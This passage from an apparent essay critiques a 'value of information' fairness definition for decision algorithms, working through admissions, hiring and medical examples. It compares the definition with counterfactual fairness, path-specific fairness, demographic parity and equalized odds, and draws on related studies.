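Taking logarithms gives a² < 2 ln 2, so the university admits everyone with an ability between −1.18 and 1.18. That is 76 per cent of the favoured group and 59 per cent of the other. The university rejects the most able applicants because most of them belong to the disfavoured group.

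The goal fails the VoI test, since a university that already knew each applicant's ability would still gain from knowing their group. But the repair in Definition 4.2 doesn't help. If a rejection keeps its value of zero, then under the closest fair goal, admitting someone inside the band is worth 0.5 if they are in the favoured group and 0 if they are in the other. Outside the band, the values are 0 and −0.5. This goal passes the test because knowing the group no longer adds anything to knowing ability. Yet the best policy based on ability still admits the same band as before. Admitting the whole favoured group and nobody else achieves the same utility, and it also meets the definition of a VoI-fair policy, because group membership is useful when it is the only input. The repair can't give the university the different purpose it needs, such as admitting able students.

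### Counterfactual and path-specific fairness

Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant's chance of admission would have been the same if they had belonged to the other group. The comparison includes any other changes that belonging to that group would have caused, such as a different grade.

Jørgensen and colleagues return to the example of the university with biased grades and add random noise to each grade, with a separate noise term for each group. An applicant's actual grade then doesn't determine the grade they would have had in the other group, which could take any value. The applicant with the highest chance of admission must have the same chance in the other group. Their chance there is an average over all the grades they might have had, so it can equal the highest chance only if every one of those grades carries that chance. Everyone in the other group must therefore have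 the highest chance, and by the same argument so must everyone in the first group. The only policies left are lotteries that give every applicant the same chance, whatever their data.

The underlying result comes from Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues' *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022). They also show that if such a university knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could select by age but still not by test score.

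The VoI-fair policy corrects each grade for the known bias, which puts three quarters of applicants on the right side of the ability threshold, compared with half under a lottery. If group membership shifted every grade by exactly the same amount, however, counterfactual fairness would allow the same correction. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform shifts to be rare, because race is likely to affect test scores in complex ways.

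In the parental leave case, counterfactual fairness is too lenient. Future leave has no effect on the application form, so every policy based on the form satisfies the rule, including the employer's.

Under path-specific fairness, the protected attribute must not affect the decision along causal paths that an analyst has marked as unfair, but it may do so along other paths. For example, an admissions committee might allow race to affect admission through academic preparation but not through access to test coaching.

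Jørgensen and colleagues apply one version of this rule to the hospital whose interviewers favour one group. If group membership causes the higher likeability scores, the analyst can mark that route as unfair, and the hospital must correct for it. Suppose instead that a third factor influences both group membership and the scores, but the hospital's records look exactly the same. Group membership then doesn't cause the scores, so the hospital satisfies the rule without correcting anything. The VoI test has the same result in both situations because it depends on what group membership predicts, not what it causes. Someone who thinks discrimination means treating people worse *because of* their group might see this as a weakness of the test.

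Nilforoshan and colleagues make another objection to these rules that relies less on intuition. They consider decision-makers who all want more graduates and differ only in how much they value admitting more minority students. For almost every possible distribution of applicants, if a policy satisfies equalized odds or path-specific fairness, the university could adopt another policy that all of these decision-makers would prefer. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, the alternative produced both more graduates and more minority admissions. A goal with a fixed bonus for minority applicants, like the repaired goal in the admissions experiment, avoids this problem.

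The theorem compares policies only by graduation and diversity, so it gives no reason to reject the view that letting race affect a decision in certain ways is wrong in itself and should be prevented even if that means fewer graduates.

### Equally able groups with unequal data

In the hardest case for the proposal, a university chooses among applicants from two groups. Ability has the same distribution in both, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but grades measure it less accurately in the minority. The noise in the grades has a variance of 2 for the minority and 1 for the majority, who make up 99 per cent of applicants. Admitting someone adds their ability minus 1 to the utility, so the university would like to admit everyone with an ability above 1, about 16 per cent of each group. This goal is VoI-fair, with ability as the essential feature.

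The university sees only grades and group membership. Its best estimate of ability is half the grade for a majority applicant and a third of the grade for a minority applicant, because minority grades are noisier. The estimate reaches 1 at a grade of 2 for the majority and 3 for the minority, so the VoI-fair policy sets a higher threshold for the minority. It admits about 7.9 per cent of the majority and 4.2 per cent of the minority. An applicant with a true ability of 2 has a 50 per cent chance of admission in the majority and a 24 per cent chance in the minority.

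Jørgensen and colleagues agree that this seems unfair. They defend the policy with a measure they call undesert, which is the size of the mistake made about a person and is zero for a correct decision. The undesert is 0.4 if the university admits someone with an ability of 0.6 or rejects someone with an ability of 1.4. When group membership is available as an input, a VoI-fair policy makes the average undesert in each group as small as the data allow. The table compares this policy with three alternatives.

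| Policy | Majority admitted | Minority admitted | Majority undesert | Minority undesert | Share of best achievable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds of 2 and 3 (VoI-fair) | 7.9% | 4.2% | 0.058 | 0.074 | 100% |
| Thresholds of 2 and 2.45 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 0.058 | 0.077 | 99.9% |
| Extra noise in majority grades, threshold of 3 for all | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.074 | 0.074 | 39% |
| Admit nobody | 0% | 0% | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0% |

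Grade thresholds of 2 and 2.45 achieve demographic parity, meaning that the university accepts equal shares of both groups. The additional minority students have an expected ability below 1, so undesert rises. If the university sets a grade threshold for each group, it can satisfy equalized odds only by admitting everybody or nobody. Admitting nobody is better because the average applicant lowers the utility. The university could instead satisfy equalized odds by making majority grades less accurate, but this would harm the majority without helping anyone in the minority.

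The case for equal rates is stronger than the comparison of undesert suggests. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, equal rates would mean admitting about 37 more people from the minority, which would lower the university's utility by 0.15 per cent. The loss is this small partly because the minority is small. If the groups were equally large, lowering the minority's threshold in this way would reduce utility by about a tenth.

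Undesert also measures mistakes by the university's goal, so admitting a weaker applicant counts as a mistake even if that person benefits from the place. Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, instead compare the average utility that decisions bring to the people in each group. If a place is worth the same to everyone who gets one, their measure favours equal admission rates here, but it does not always do so. In their admissions example, a completed degree has a monetary value of 170,000 and an uncompleted one is worth nothing. If a university admits 80 per cent of both groups but their completion rates differ by 20 percentage points, the average gap between the groups is 0.8 × 0.2 × 170,000 = 27,200, despite demographic parity.

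Jørgensen and colleagues would prefer to reduce the noise in the minority's grades. For example, averaging two independent tests of the same quality for each minority applicant would halve the noise variance and lower the threshold to 2. This is a convincing remedy for next year's applicants, but the university still has to choose a row of the table for this year's.

### What a fair goal still allows

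Better data would also help an employer who is hiring for physically demanding work and knows only the applicants' hair length. In this example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two groups differ in average strength and in average hair length, and hair length is otherwise unrelated to strength. The employer's utility is the strength of the people hired, which is fair when strength is the essential feature. The VoI-fair policy is to hire everyone whose hair length is on one side of the average, so an applicant could change the outcome with a haircut.

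Hair length is useful here only because it reveals the group. Jørgensen and colleagues motivate their proposal by arguing that, under a fair goal, proxies are not a concern because the program has no incentive to infer the protected attribute. The hair example shows that this holds only when the essential features are known. They concede that the policy seems unfair, but doubt that ignoring the only available information would be better.

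The recommendation changes if strength is not an essential feature. Among weighted sums of group membership, hair length and strength, the closest fair goal then measures each person's strength relative to the average of their own group. Hair length does not help predict this relative strength, so the VoI-fair policy treats all applicants alike.

A plainly bad goal can also pass the test. In the hospital example, suppose the utility falls whenever a new employee's patients recover, and medical qualifications are the essential feature. Group membership affects recovery only through qualifications, so the goal is VoI-fair, yet maximizing this utility means hiring the least qualified doctors. Jørgensen and colleagues respond that one would have to reconsider the original goal. They present VoI-fairness as necessary but not sufficient for a fair decision.

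### Essential features and intuitions

In the hair example, a dispute about hair length becomes a dispute about whether strength is a legitimate ground for hiring. Jørgensen and colleagues reply that other frameworks need similar judgments, since path-specific fairness requires an analyst to decide which routes are unfair. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers path-specific fairness, but demographic parity requires no such choice once the groups are fixed, although its supporters still have to explain why differences in qualifications shouldn't matter. Managers and lawyers can at least discuss which facts are legitimate grounds without using mathematics.

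The freedom to revise the essential features also makes the proposal hard to refute. Jørgensen and colleagues write in the 2026 abstract that they know of no intuitively fair policy that violates VoI-fairness, and that where VoI-fairness recommends a policy that seems unfair, no realizable policy is fair. But if a critic finds the hair-length policy unacceptable, they suggest that the critic may not really regard strength as essential. Any counterexample can then be treated as a reason to choose different features. The claim would be a real test of the proposal only if someone fixed the essential features before seeing which policy they lead to.

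Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters have softened their overall claim. In the abstract of the 2025 revision, they promised better answers than existing fairness notions give. In the 2026 abstract, they say that their approach "sometimes provides answers that better align with intuitive judgments". The milder wording fits the evidence better, given the cases of unequal data and hair length. They still say in the introduction that they believe the framework captures intuitive fairness better than existing definitions do, and they call human intuition the "ultimate arbiter".

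An experiment by Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) gives some reason to doubt that arbiter. They asked 109 science and engineering students in Zurich to assess how an employment agency had allocated job coaching to Black and white job seekers. Half chose one of four measures of fairness straight away. The other half first considered how much each outcome benefited a job seeker, and whether people who would go on to find work deserved coaching more. In the first group, 19 of 54 students chose to compare the accuracy of the agency's predictions, and 17 chose to compare the share of people who had received coaching among those who would find work after it. In the second group, 6 of 55 chose the first measure and 31 chose the second.

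Kandul and colleagues conclude that perceptions of fairness are malleable, but the study's design may explain part of the shift. Students in the second group reached a measure by answering two questions. Three of the six possible combinations of answers led to the measure that 31 of them ended up with, so random answers would have produced a similar result.

Ratings of the allocation's fairness did not differ significantly between the two halves. This is mildly reassuring for Jørgensen and colleagues, who appeal to judgments about particular decisions rather than preferences among rules. But students tended to rate the allocation as less fair when their chosen measure showed a larger gap between the groups. People like them might well object to admitting 7.9 per cent of one group and 4.2 per cent of another that is equally able.

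### Earlier work on goals

Jørgensen and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work that characterises fairness as a property of the utility function. *Learning to Be Fair* and the work of Ashurst and colleagues came close, as did *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, which recommends judging algorithms by their consequences.

The best-known example of an unfair goal comes from medicine. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future health costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The researchers traced the problem to the choice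 of what to predict and showed that predicting a more direct measure of health would reduce it.

The VoI test leads to the same diagnosis. If medical need is the essential feature, race would still help predict costs for someone who already knew how sick each patient was, so the goal of predicting costs accurately fails the test. Obermeyer and colleagues reached their conclusion without the formal test, by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same risk score. So the idea that a program's goal can make it unfair was already familiar by 2023. The proposal's new contribution is a definition that applies to any goal, once someone has decided which features are essential.
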